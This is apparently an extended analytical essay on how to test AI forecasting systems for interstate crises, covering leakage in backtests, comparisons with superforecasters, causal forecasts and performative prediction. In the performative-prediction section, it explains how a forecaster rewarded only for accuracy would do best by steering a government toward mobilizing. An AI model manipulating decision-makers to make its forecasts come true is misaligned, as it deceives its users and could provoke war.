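Splitting the cases by date does not work for a language model whose training text covers both sides of the split. If a developer asks such a model what the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev will do in October 1962, the model has already been trained on many accounts of what he did. The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

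In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could ignore what they had learned about past events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and about 275 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the models had done so, they should have scored about equally well on both sets, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but just 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavily reported events leave a stronger trace in the training data. Famous crises are likely to be among the cases where the instruction works least well.

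The newer questions do not seem to have been much harder. Early forecasts by Metaculus's human users had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones.

Reading a model's explanation does not reliably reveal leakage. When Li and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning, over 98% of the explanations did not mention events after the cutoff, yet the gap remained. It was larger in models trained to reason. One Gemini model suggested 10–20% as a historical guide, then gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. The lower figure could reflect leakage or sensible judgment, since a ceasefire was unlikely anyway, and an auditor could not tell which from the explanation.

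Leakage may not explain all of the gap. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their training data ended, so the models could not have seen the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's training data legitimately contains more information about the situation just before its cutoff than about the situation a year later. Zhang and Stadie prove that the advantage this gives on earlier questions cannot be distinguished from leakage using scores and outcomes alone, however many questions the test includes.

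The best evidence of leakage in Li and colleagues' study is that GPT-5.1's scores worsened sharply around its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's did so around its own cutoff a few months later. This suggests leakage because knowledge of outcomes stops at the cutoff, while useful background knowledge should go out of date gradually.

Even slight leakage can distort a test. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way toward the true outcome, it removes a share

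*w*(2 − *w*)

of the Brier score. Suppose a system would honestly have given a 60% chance of a war that did break out, for a score of 0.16. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, it becomes 80% and the score falls to 0.04. Half the leak brings three-quarters of the benefit. The benefit is greatest when the outcome was surprising and widely reported, as with Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973. These are the crises on which a buyer would most like to see a system succeed.

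Leakage can also come from outside the model. Many forecasting systems search the web, and developers restrict the search to pages published before the forecast. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The search engine had ranked old pages using newer information. Another page, supposedly from January 2024, highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

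The choice of question can also reveal the answer. If a test held in 2026 asks whether two states will go to war before 2030, and the answer is already known, it must be yes, because "no" could not be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. They suggest using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed.

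### Case histories written with hindsight

To test a system on an old crisis, someone has to describe the situation as it stood before the outcome. The most convenient source is a history. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) turns the ICB project's crisis narratives into a dataset of individual events, so a developer can present a crisis move by move, which is more precise than a summary. The dataset also captures events more completely and accurately than earlier datasets.

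People who write narratives of past crises know how each one ended. A historian of July 1914 will describe the Austrian ultimatum to Serbia at length and leave out many disputes that occupied diplomats that month and came to nothing. Cutting the narrative off on July 25 removes the later events, but the historian still chose the earlier ones because they turned out to matter.

Newspapers and diplomatic cables from the time are better material, because their writers did not know the outcome. The developer should take all the items from a given day or a random sample of them, since a hand-picked selection reintroduces hindsight. Collecting this material is laborious, and many governments have not released their cables.

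### Ways to keep the answer hidden

A model trained only on text from before a crisis could not know how it ended. Finance researchers also risk testing models on share prices the models have already seen. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends a strict publication cutoff on training text for each test period. It also recommends making models cite evidence from before the decision, though Li and colleagues' results suggest that such citations would be weak evidence that a model had not used later knowledge.

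A model trained on text up to 1961 could forecast the Cuban missile crisis without having the outcome in its training data, but it would not be the model for sale. It would have far less text to learn from, and none of that text would cover modern weapons or politics. Zhang and Stadie consider such models too outdated to stand in for current ones. At best, a successful forecast would show that the general approach can work.

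They suggest using an existing model with an earlier cutoff as a control. Suppose the firm's model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions settled before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the control, whose training data contains none of the answers, scores 0.22 and 0.25. The control's score worsened by 0.03 without any leakage, so the other 0.05 of the 0.08 gap in the firm's model is probably leakage. Without it, the firm's model would score about 0.17 on the earlier questions. This assumes that both models benefit equally from recent information. If the control is too weak to use that information, the method will exaggerate the leakage. The method can help with events of the past few years but not with the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, because no modern model has a cutoff that early.

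Another approach is to disguise the crisis by changing names, places and dates, but other details can still identify it. The Cuban missile crisis is easy to recognize in any account of a superpower finding a rival's missiles on a nearby island. If the developer also removes the island, the missiles and the naval blockade, little remains from which to forecast. A tester can ask the system to identify each disguised case and discard the ones it recognizes. But a system that cannot name a crisis may still be influenced by its outcome, just as the models in Li and colleagues' study were influenced by events absent from their output. Disguise is still useful as a check, because if accuracy drops sharply when the names change, the original score probably depended heavily on memory.

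The cleanest test cases are crises that began after the model's training ended. Developers publish cutoff dates, but a model may know about later events. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It could have guessed the date, because the press had already discussed a possible meeting by October. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer does not later add new facts to its standing instructions.

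About five crises occur worldwide each year, so a system released in January 2026 would have had four or five clean test cases by December, perhaps including the Middle East conflict that *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* followed. A firm that replaces its system every six months will have at most two or three clean cases for the version it is selling, unless it keeps running and scoring the old versions.

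## Testing on crises as they happen

Forecasts recorded before a crisis ends are the strongest evidence a developer can offer, because the forecaster cannot already have learned the outcome, which rules out leakage. Recording them in advance also stops the developer from rewording a question, moving a deadline or dropping an awkward case once the outcome is known.

Testing on crises as they happen works only if someone keeps all the forecasts, including the failures. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. At fair odds, the chance of multiplying a stake that much by luck is at most 1 in 57,000. The system probably had some skill, unless tens of thousands of people tried the same thing and only the winner talked about it. Smaller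 gains are much easier to get by luck, since anyone betting at fair odds has up to an even chance of doubling their money.

A government cannot publish forecasts about a hostile neighbor, but it can deposit each one with an outside auditor, along with the date, the exact question and the version of the system. The auditor would later score all of them, including those that predicted nothing would happen.

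### What human forecasters have achieved

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) begins with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about where the Cold War was heading. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected some 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts and waited to see which came true. Typically, the experts predicted whether a measure such as a country's economic growth or defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. They barely beat chance, and simple rules that projected recent trends did better than they did. Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not happen.

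From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held a forecasting tournament with nearly 500 questions, most with deadlines between a month and a year away. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011 and whether the price of gold would pass a certain level. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The most accurate 2% of its volunteers became known as superforecasters.

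In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) compared the probabilities analysts gave in 1,514 forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Canadian intelligence reports on the Middle East and Africa written between 2005 and 2011. Calibration and discrimination were both very good. The analysts' main error was underconfidence, which was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy. They did much better than Tetlock's experts, but the two groups answered different questions. The Canadian analysts also chose what to forecast, and an intelligence report can contain many safe predictions.

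The headline results of these studies pool all subjects, so they do not show how well anyone forecast escalation between states. But the number of crises roughly limits how much evidence the studies could have gathered. At about five crises a year worldwide, 42% of which escalate, the study periods would have contained roughly the following numbers.

| Record | Size | Crises in the period | Escalations |
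|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | 28,000 forecasts | 100 | 42 |
| Good Judgment tournament | 500 questions | 20 | 8 |
| Canadian analysts | 1,514 forecasts | 35 | 15 |

The true numbers must be lower, because no study asked about every crisis and the Canadian reports covered only two regions. Even if the tournament had asked ten questions about each crisis, its evidence on escalation would have come from about eight cases, hardly more than the six in the firm's table.

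### Machines catch up

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions about events that have not yet happened. Half are "dataset questions," which a program generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The benchmark converts the Brier score into an index,

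100 × (1 − √Brier score),

so someone who always answers 50% scores 50 and someone who is always certain and right scores 100.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that superforecasters were still modestly more accurate than GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. A later post from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated the trend to project parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would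 arise by luck 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

By October, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the index and the best AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored just over 61. Harford points out that someone would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened, which is well above guessing but far from perfect.

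The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions over the same months. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. On the 99 questions both sides answered in the spring of 2026, a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 1.25 points a question, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. On a yes-or-no question, one point is the difference between giving the actual outcome a 60.6% chance and giving it 60%. The professionals' 20-point lead in mid-2025 was roughly equivalent to 60% against 49%.

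Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the next season's result along with the earlier ones.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is tiny compared with the variation between questions (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

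In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A few weeks before the end, bots held five of the top ten places, and a bot called laertes led with 661 points, while the best human had 621. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Percentile ranks in the Cup can also make a bot's performance look better than it was. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot placed 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, within the top 3%, but also 33rd of the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions.

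### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasts. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although randomized trials had shown that teams do better than individuals. Some market questions also require little judgment, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

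The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Metaculus's results already address much of this objection, because its professionals forecast the same questions at the same time as the bots and their answers count as a team's. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin," but the 2026 results no longer support that.

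A more serious objection is that a system could appear skilled on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price for each of these questions, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. When traders pay 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, they think the event has about a 36% chance. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

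In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) used 423,396 forecasts to measure how well a forecaster could score by copying market prices. Submitting every price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on market questions. Of the 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for multiple tests. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, little better than answering 50% every time.

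The two entries that came closest to beating the price were Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6. They had also seen the price, and one wrote that 36% looked about right. The public debate had singled out both entries before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to judge them without the correction. Without it, both beat the price (*p* = 0.004 and 0.017), though the superforecasters' score rests on only 57 market questions. The copying objection therefore applies to most of the entries, but probably not to Cassi's system.

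Two tests outside ForecastBench differ on whether AI forecasts add information to market forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than the consensus on busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus beat the consensus alone, so its forecasts contained information the traders had missed. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, which Good Judgment summarizes, an AI only matched the market and, according to its explanation, had "relied heavily on market-based trackers."

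On balance, the best systems now forecast ordinary public questions about as well as very good human forecasters. Failing to find a difference does not prove that the two are equal, and the spring results are consistent with a modest human lead. Still, an official who would listen to a superforecaster about next quarter's oil price has little reason to ignore a leading AI. Whether the official should also listen to the AI about a border crisis depends on how well these systems forecast in crises.

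### The first days of the Iran war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* is a rare test of language models on a crisis that began after their training ended. It follows the 2026 Middle East conflict from February 27, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, to March 6. The researchers picked 11 moments in that week, such as the first strikes, a halt in Qatar's gas production and the appointment of a new supreme leader in Tehran. For each, they gave five models only news published before that moment. The pool of articles grew from 158 to 1,787 over the week, and the researchers left out the oldest ones once the text passed 480,000 characters. The models then gave probabilities for 42 checkable developments.

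The score is 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would earn 0.50. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* reports these averages across the models:

| Theme | Questions | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | Will Iran retaliate militarily? | 0.74 |
| Crossing of thresholds | 13 | Will NATO become involved? | 0.67 |
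| Economic shocks | 9 | Will natural gas prices rise significantly? | 0.79 |
| Political signals | 7 | Will Iran pursue a ceasefire? | 0.67 |
| All | 42 | | 0.72 |

The models did best on economics, where a halt in gas production has fairly predictable effects, and worse on government choices, which the defending state at the border needs to predict. Their lowest average score was 0.55, on questions about whether the war would spread further after nine countries had become involved. All five rated further expansion as likely, and two scored below 0.50.

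Unlike the Brier score, this score rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who states 70% can expect a score of 0.58, while one who claims the event is certain can expect 0.70. The researchers acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the scores and warn against using the scores to rank the models. This flaw may partly explain why GPT-5.4 came last, with 0.63, while a much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B, tied for first with 0.75.

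The study also falls short of a true live test. The researchers chose the 11 moments with some hindsight, partly by asking five people in the region which ones they remembered most vividly. They also chose this crisis because it had become a war, which gave an advantage to any model inclined to expect escalation. And one answer labeled February 28 discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to March 3. The label may be wrong, or later news may have entered the test because a news site updated an old page. Forecasts submitted on the day would have avoided this doubt.

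Even with perfect dates, 42 questions about one war would be worth far fewer than 42 independent cases. Whether Iran would keep attacking tankers, whether navies would escort merchant ships and whether oil prices would swing all depended on what Iran did in the Strait of Hormuz, so a model that misjudged Iran's willingness to fight would have gone wrong on many questions at once. If the correlation between results on different questions is 0.2, the effective sample size is about 4.6, and if it is 0.5, about 2. Adding questions about the same war would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 when the correlation is 0.2. Using five models doesn't provide five independent tests either, since they read the same news about the same events. The study therefore provides only one case for testing whether a system can forecast wars in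 general.

### From ordinary questions to rare ones

Because live crises are rare, developers would like to rely on the thousands of ordinary questions their systems have already answered. They can argue that forecasting is a general skill, because a good forecaster of elections or military action has to find the right base rate, read the news carefully, notice what has changed and avoid overconfidence.

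Some evidence supports this. Metaculus's spring questions covered subjects including cryptocurrency, health, law, geopolitics and nuclear risk, and the bots nearly matched the professionals across the whole set. De Neufville used to think that machines lacked the judgment for forecasting but now believes that people often substitute judgment for analysis they have no time to do. For one question, an AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A system that can do a week of research in half an hour would also be useful on the first day of a crisis. The Iran study also provides modest support, since the average score in each theme was higher than the score for always answering 50%.

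But skill on ordinary questions would carry over fully only if a crisis resembled them in the information available, the feedback forecasters receive and the incentives others have to deceive them.

Forecasters have different information in a crisis because what matters most is often secret or undecided. On an ordinary market question, they can start from a price that already combines the views of many traders. In a border crisis there may be no market, or only a few traders guessing from the same public reports. ForecastBench's basic models lost almost all their advantage over guessing when they had no price to start from. Leading systems would lose less because they can search for evidence themselves, but they might still lose some.

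Feedback is a bigger problem. A developer who scores a thousand forecasts a year can discover that events given 90% happen only 80% of the time, and correct for it. Five crises a year are too few to reveal such an error. Forecasters may even learn the wrong habit from ordinary questions. According to Dominus, about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders thought the answer was nearly settled. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That advice is sound for most questions, but in a crisis the status quo may be about to end.

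*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) explains how testing forecasts on events as they happen can mislead. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the average wait for one is 50 years. Until one happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%.

An average over many questions can also hide very poor forecasts on the few that matter. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, of which five concern escalation. Its Brier score is 0.10 on the other 995 but 0.60 on those five, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% each time. Its overall Brier score rises only from 0.100 to 0.1025, and its ForecastBench index falls from 68.4 to 68.0, changes too small for anyone looking at a leaderboard to notice.

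Success on one kind of forecasting question does not seem to transfer automatically to others. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Human and AI superforecasters with excellent records on other subjects have also underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year, and it did. One such miss proves little, because one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

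Deception is the condition that ordinary questions test least. Few people gain from misleading forecasters about how many cars Tesla will deliver, one of Metaculus's questions, but the neighbor at the border may gain a great deal if the defending government misreads its intentions. On the eve of the Iran war, reports described progress in the talks between Washington and Tehran. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave these reports considerable weight and raised their estimates that the United States would favor sanctions and diplomacy over force. Claude's estimate was much lower, and the strikes began the next day. The models were right to discount Iranian officials' threats of unlimited retaliation. Some of them gave too much weight to signs of peace, but one war cannot show whether that is a general weakness.

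An adversary could also exploit a forecasting system. If it had access to the same model, it could test different public statements and troop movements on the model until the forecast changed the way it wanted. Today's leaderboard questions do not test a system against an opponent who can do this.

A system's record on ordinary questions is therefore a good reason to choose it over another and to trust it with research and base rates. But the record gives little support for the firm's 90%, because ordinary questions rarely reveal the errors that would make that number wrong.

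### Questions that could test the link

Researchers can test how far the skill carries over to wars by asking about events that are more common but share some of the same features. To be useful, each question needs a deadline and a public test, as in these examples for two hostile states, A and B.

| Question | What it shares with a major crisis | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilization: will A move another brigade to within 50 km of the border in the next 30 days? | A may hide the move or call it an exercise | A has not had to decide whether to fight |
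| Ceasefire: will A and B go seven days without firing on each other in the next 30 days? | Both sides misstate what they would accept | Fighting has already revealed some of each side's strength and resolve |
| Limited strike: will A attack a target inside B in the next 30 days, without serious clashes following within two weeks? | A must decide to use force and keep the timing secret | A's leaders may choose it because they expect no war |

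Mobilizations are the easiest to check, because commercial satellites can photograph them. Researchers can also use them to test one kind of deception directly, by comparing what A's government announced with what its army did. Limited strikes are closest to the outcome officials fear. Herlé found that models identified ongoing disputes well but predicted their beginnings poorly, which suggests that new moves will be harder to forecast than whether fighting will continue.

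Suppose researchers follow 30 rivalries and ask all three kinds of question about each one every quarter, which makes 360 questions a year. If 5% of the answers are yes, they will have 54 yes answers after three years, while about six crises will have escalated worldwide. Answers about the same rivalry will be correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, the first year's questions provide as much information as about 84 independent ones, and all three years' questions only as much as about 94. Following 60 rivalries instead would provide as much as about 167 in the first year alone. The researchers should therefore add rivalries rather than years when they can find more rivalries to follow.

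Many systems should answer these questions, along with a few hundred ordinary ones from the same period. The researchers could check whether the systems that best forecast elections and interest rates are also best on mobilizations, and whether those best on mobilizations are also best on limited strikes. They should score each kind of question separately, compare every system with a rule that predicts no change, and record what happens when a government lies. If a system's lead over that rule shrinks from ordinary questions to mobilizations, and again on limited strikes, a buyer should expect the lead to be smaller still in a crisis that could become a war.

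## Testing forecasts of how an adversary would answer a move

The firm's forecast begins with a condition, "if the border is reinforced." The government will see only the result of the option it takes, and the records of past crises likewise contain only the results of the options that were taken.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

The firm's 90% forecast that the adversary will stand down "if the border is reinforced" can be read as conditional or causal. The conditional reading is how often adversaries stand down in crises where governments reinforce, which statisticians write as P(stands down | reinforced). The official needs the causal reading, which is how likely the adversary would be to stand down in this crisis if the government reinforced, whatever led it to do so. Statisticians write this as P(stands down | do(reinforced)).

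The two differ because governments have reasons for what they do. In Alexander's example, voters may turn to the opposition because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy may follow an opposition victory that did not cause it. Similarly, governments tend to reinforce when they think an attack is likely.

In an invented set of 200 border crises, 100 adversaries are serious about attacking and 100 are just posturing. Governments have decent intelligence, so they reinforce against 80 of the serious adversaries but only 20 of the posturing ones. The table shows how many adversaries stood down.

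| | Serious adversaries | Posturing adversaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reinforced | 48 of 80 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Government held back | 8 of 20 (40%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Reinforcement helps against both kinds of adversary. Yet adversaries stood down less often when governments reinforced, because most of those crises were the dangerous ones. To find the causal figures, we apply the rates in each row to all 200 crises:

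- if every government reinforced, 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75% would stand down;
- if none did, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% would.

Reinforcement looks harmful by six percentage points in the conditional figures, but it actually helps by 15. This distortion is in addition to the selection of which disputes become crises, and it would remain even in a complete list of disputes.

The firm's 90% could instead overstate the effect of reinforcement. If past governments reinforced mainly when they had the larger army, their adversaries may have backed down because of the army rather than the reinforcement.

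Forecasters can reduce the problem by holding the other relevant facts fixed and changing only the move. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of such conditional forecasts. An AI system can easily produce one for every combination of facts. But ten yes-or-no facts make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, about twice the number of crises in the International Crisis Behavior catalogue, so researchers could check very few of the forecasts against history. In the invented example, the most important fact is whether the adversary is serious, which the adversary has a strong reason to hide. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no study of how well it works.

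### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a system forecasts a 70% chance of attack, the government sends reinforcements in response, and the neighbor withdraws its troops. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49 even though it may have prevented a war, while a rival system's 10% forecast gets an excellent 0.01. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors predict a disease in order to prevent it, and preventing it can make the prediction look wrong.

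A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it expects a default, which makes default more likely. In a crisis, a forecast of war could lead a government to mobilize, which could provoke its neighbor into attacking first.

Perdomo and colleagues call predictions that influence their own outcome "performative." Standard machine-learning theory assumes that a model faces the same mix of cases whatever it predicts. In their theory, using a model with settings *θ* produces its own mix of cases, *D*(*θ*). They therefore judge the model by its performative risk,

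PR(*θ*) = the average error of model *θ* on cases drawn from *D*(*θ*).

When a model's results drift, developers usually retrain it on newer data. To see what that does here, suppose the government reinforces more heavily the higher the forecast, so that a stated probability *q* leads to an actual chance of attack of

0.6 − 0.5*q*.

Suppose a system forecasts a 60% chance of attack, the government takes precautions, and attacks occur 30% of the time. The developer retrains the system to forecast 30%, the government relaxes, and attacks rise to 45%. With further retraining, the attack rate moves to 37.5%, then about 41%, and eventually settles at 40%, where the forecast matches the outcome it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They prove that retraining leads to one under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a limited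 change in outcomes.

A border crisis can easily break that condition. Suppose the government reinforces only when the forecast is above 50%, and that reinforcing cuts the risk of attack from 70% to 10%. If the model forecasts 70%, the government reinforces and the risk falls to 10%. If the model is then retrained to forecast 10%, the government doesn't reinforce and the risk goes back to 70%, so repeated retraining would move the forecast between 10% and 70% forever.

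The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public forecasts can defeat themselves like this, and concluded that accurate economic forecasting is generally impossible. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always get around the problem by randomizing. In the border example, the system could say slightly less than 50% two-thirds of the time and slightly more than 50% the rest of the time. Attacks would then occur in

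⅔ × 70% + ⅓ × 10% = 50%

of cases, as forecast. But the system would always say about 50%, which would tell the official nothing about whether to reinforce. Perdomo also proves the general point: forecasts can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Rewarding a system for accuracy can make it dangerous. In a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning about events from steering them. Suppose the chance of war is 50% if the government holds back and 95% if it mobilizes. The lowest expected Brier score a forecaster can achieve is 0.25 if the government holds back and about 0.05 if it mobilizes. A system trained only to reduce its own error would do best by issuing whatever forecast made the government mobilize.

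The theory also covers people who change their behavior because they know how a model works. A neighbor that learned about the 50% threshold could limit its visible preparations to keep the forecast at 45%. But the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same response, whereas an adversary learns from one crisis to the next. Retraining also requires many new cases after each change, and only about five crises occur each year.

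### Ways to score these forecasts

An auditor can seal a forecast until the crisis is over, so that it cannot affect the outcome, and then score it in the usual way. But officials cannot act on a sealed warning, and few would agree to leave one unread while troops gathered on their own border. Sealing is more practical for crises between other states, in which the government running the test has no move to make.

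Another remedy is to have the system forecast the result of every option before the government chooses, and then score only the forecast for the option the government took. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial tool that forecasts what will happen if a condition holds and if it doesn't, producing both forecasts together to keep them consistent. Suppose the firm's system gives a 90% chance that the neighbor will stand down if the government reinforces, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If the government reinforces and the neighbor withdraws, the auditor scores only the 90% forecast, so a warning that worked no longer counts as a false alarm.

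This leaves the forecast for the option not taken untested. A system that gave 90% and 85% would get the same score, even though its forecasts would have made reinforcement look almost pointless. A seller who wants the system to seem indispensable can attach an alarming probability to the option the government is unlikely to choose.

Scoring forecasts only for the option taken can also favor the wrong system. In the 200 invented crises, a system that gave 66% with reinforcement and 72% without would match the recorded rates exactly. A system that gave the correct causal figures, 75% and 60%, would have a Brier score about 0.011 worse. The auditor would therefore prefer the first system, even though reinforcing works and that system's forecasts would discourage it.

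The conflict disappears if the systems have the information the governments had. In the example, the conditional and causal figures are the same when only serious adversaries, or only posturing ones, are counted. An auditor should therefore record why the government chose its move and, where secrecy allows, give the system the intelligence behind the choice. Medical researchers avoid the problem by assigning treatments at random. A government would not decide at random whether to defend a border, but it might randomize smaller choices, such as which of two similar border posts gets an extra patrol first.

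### Replaying a game with one change

In a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed to misunderstand what a condition was. According to Alexander, experts at the institute expect gradual improvement. In November 2026 they still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

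To properly test a forecast of how an adversary would answer a move, researchers need a world they can run more than once, because history shows only one outcome. IARPA proposed this in 2017, with forecasters reading reports of computer-played games of *Civilization*. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modeled on *Civilization*, in which computer-run civilizations found cities, develop technology, negotiate and fight. To test a causal forecast, researchers copy a saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilization's treasury, and play on. The original and the copy show what happens without and with the change.

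A larger study with the same title, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), tested 24 language models on conditional forecasts. The researchers paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and replayed each 1,000 times, which gave them close estimates of the true probability of each event. The models read a report on the position and made forecasts, then learned one true fact about what happened later and forecast again. The score is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability given that fact.

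| Forecast | Average squared gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 24 models | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True probability without the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

No model beat the base rate. When the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged how far. On average, they would have done about as well by ignoring the fact. These scores probably understate what the best systems can do, because the researchers ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting where they could. The models also saw only a report, while the replays started from the full state of the game.

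This test measured conditional forecasts, not causal ones, because its facts were things that simply happened. Lee and colleagues tested causal forecasts with a simulated epidemic, asking models how many people would catch the disease if a share of the population were vaccinated. All 23 models that gave complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Epidemics follow equations found in many textbooks, so the models had a well-understood mechanism to draw on.

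Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested causal forecasts in Freeciv. They edited saved games in eleven ways, changing, for example, a civilization's treasury, its personality or its attitude toward others. They ran each edited game beside an unedited copy and a placebo copy, whose edit should have had little or no effect. Most of the eleven models tested predicted the direction of an effect better than chance. Nine scored below −0.3 on predicting the size of effects, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for assuming no effect. The models shifted their forecasts as much for placebos as for real changes. Models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not consistently good at causal ones.

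The firm's system may overreact in the same way in the border case, treating any move that a question mentions as important. The buyer can easily check this by asking the question with an irrelevant condition, such as "if the government repaints its border posts." If the forecast changes, the system is reacting to the wording. That would be a good reason to distrust its 90% figure, though passing the test would not prove that it judges reinforcement correctly.

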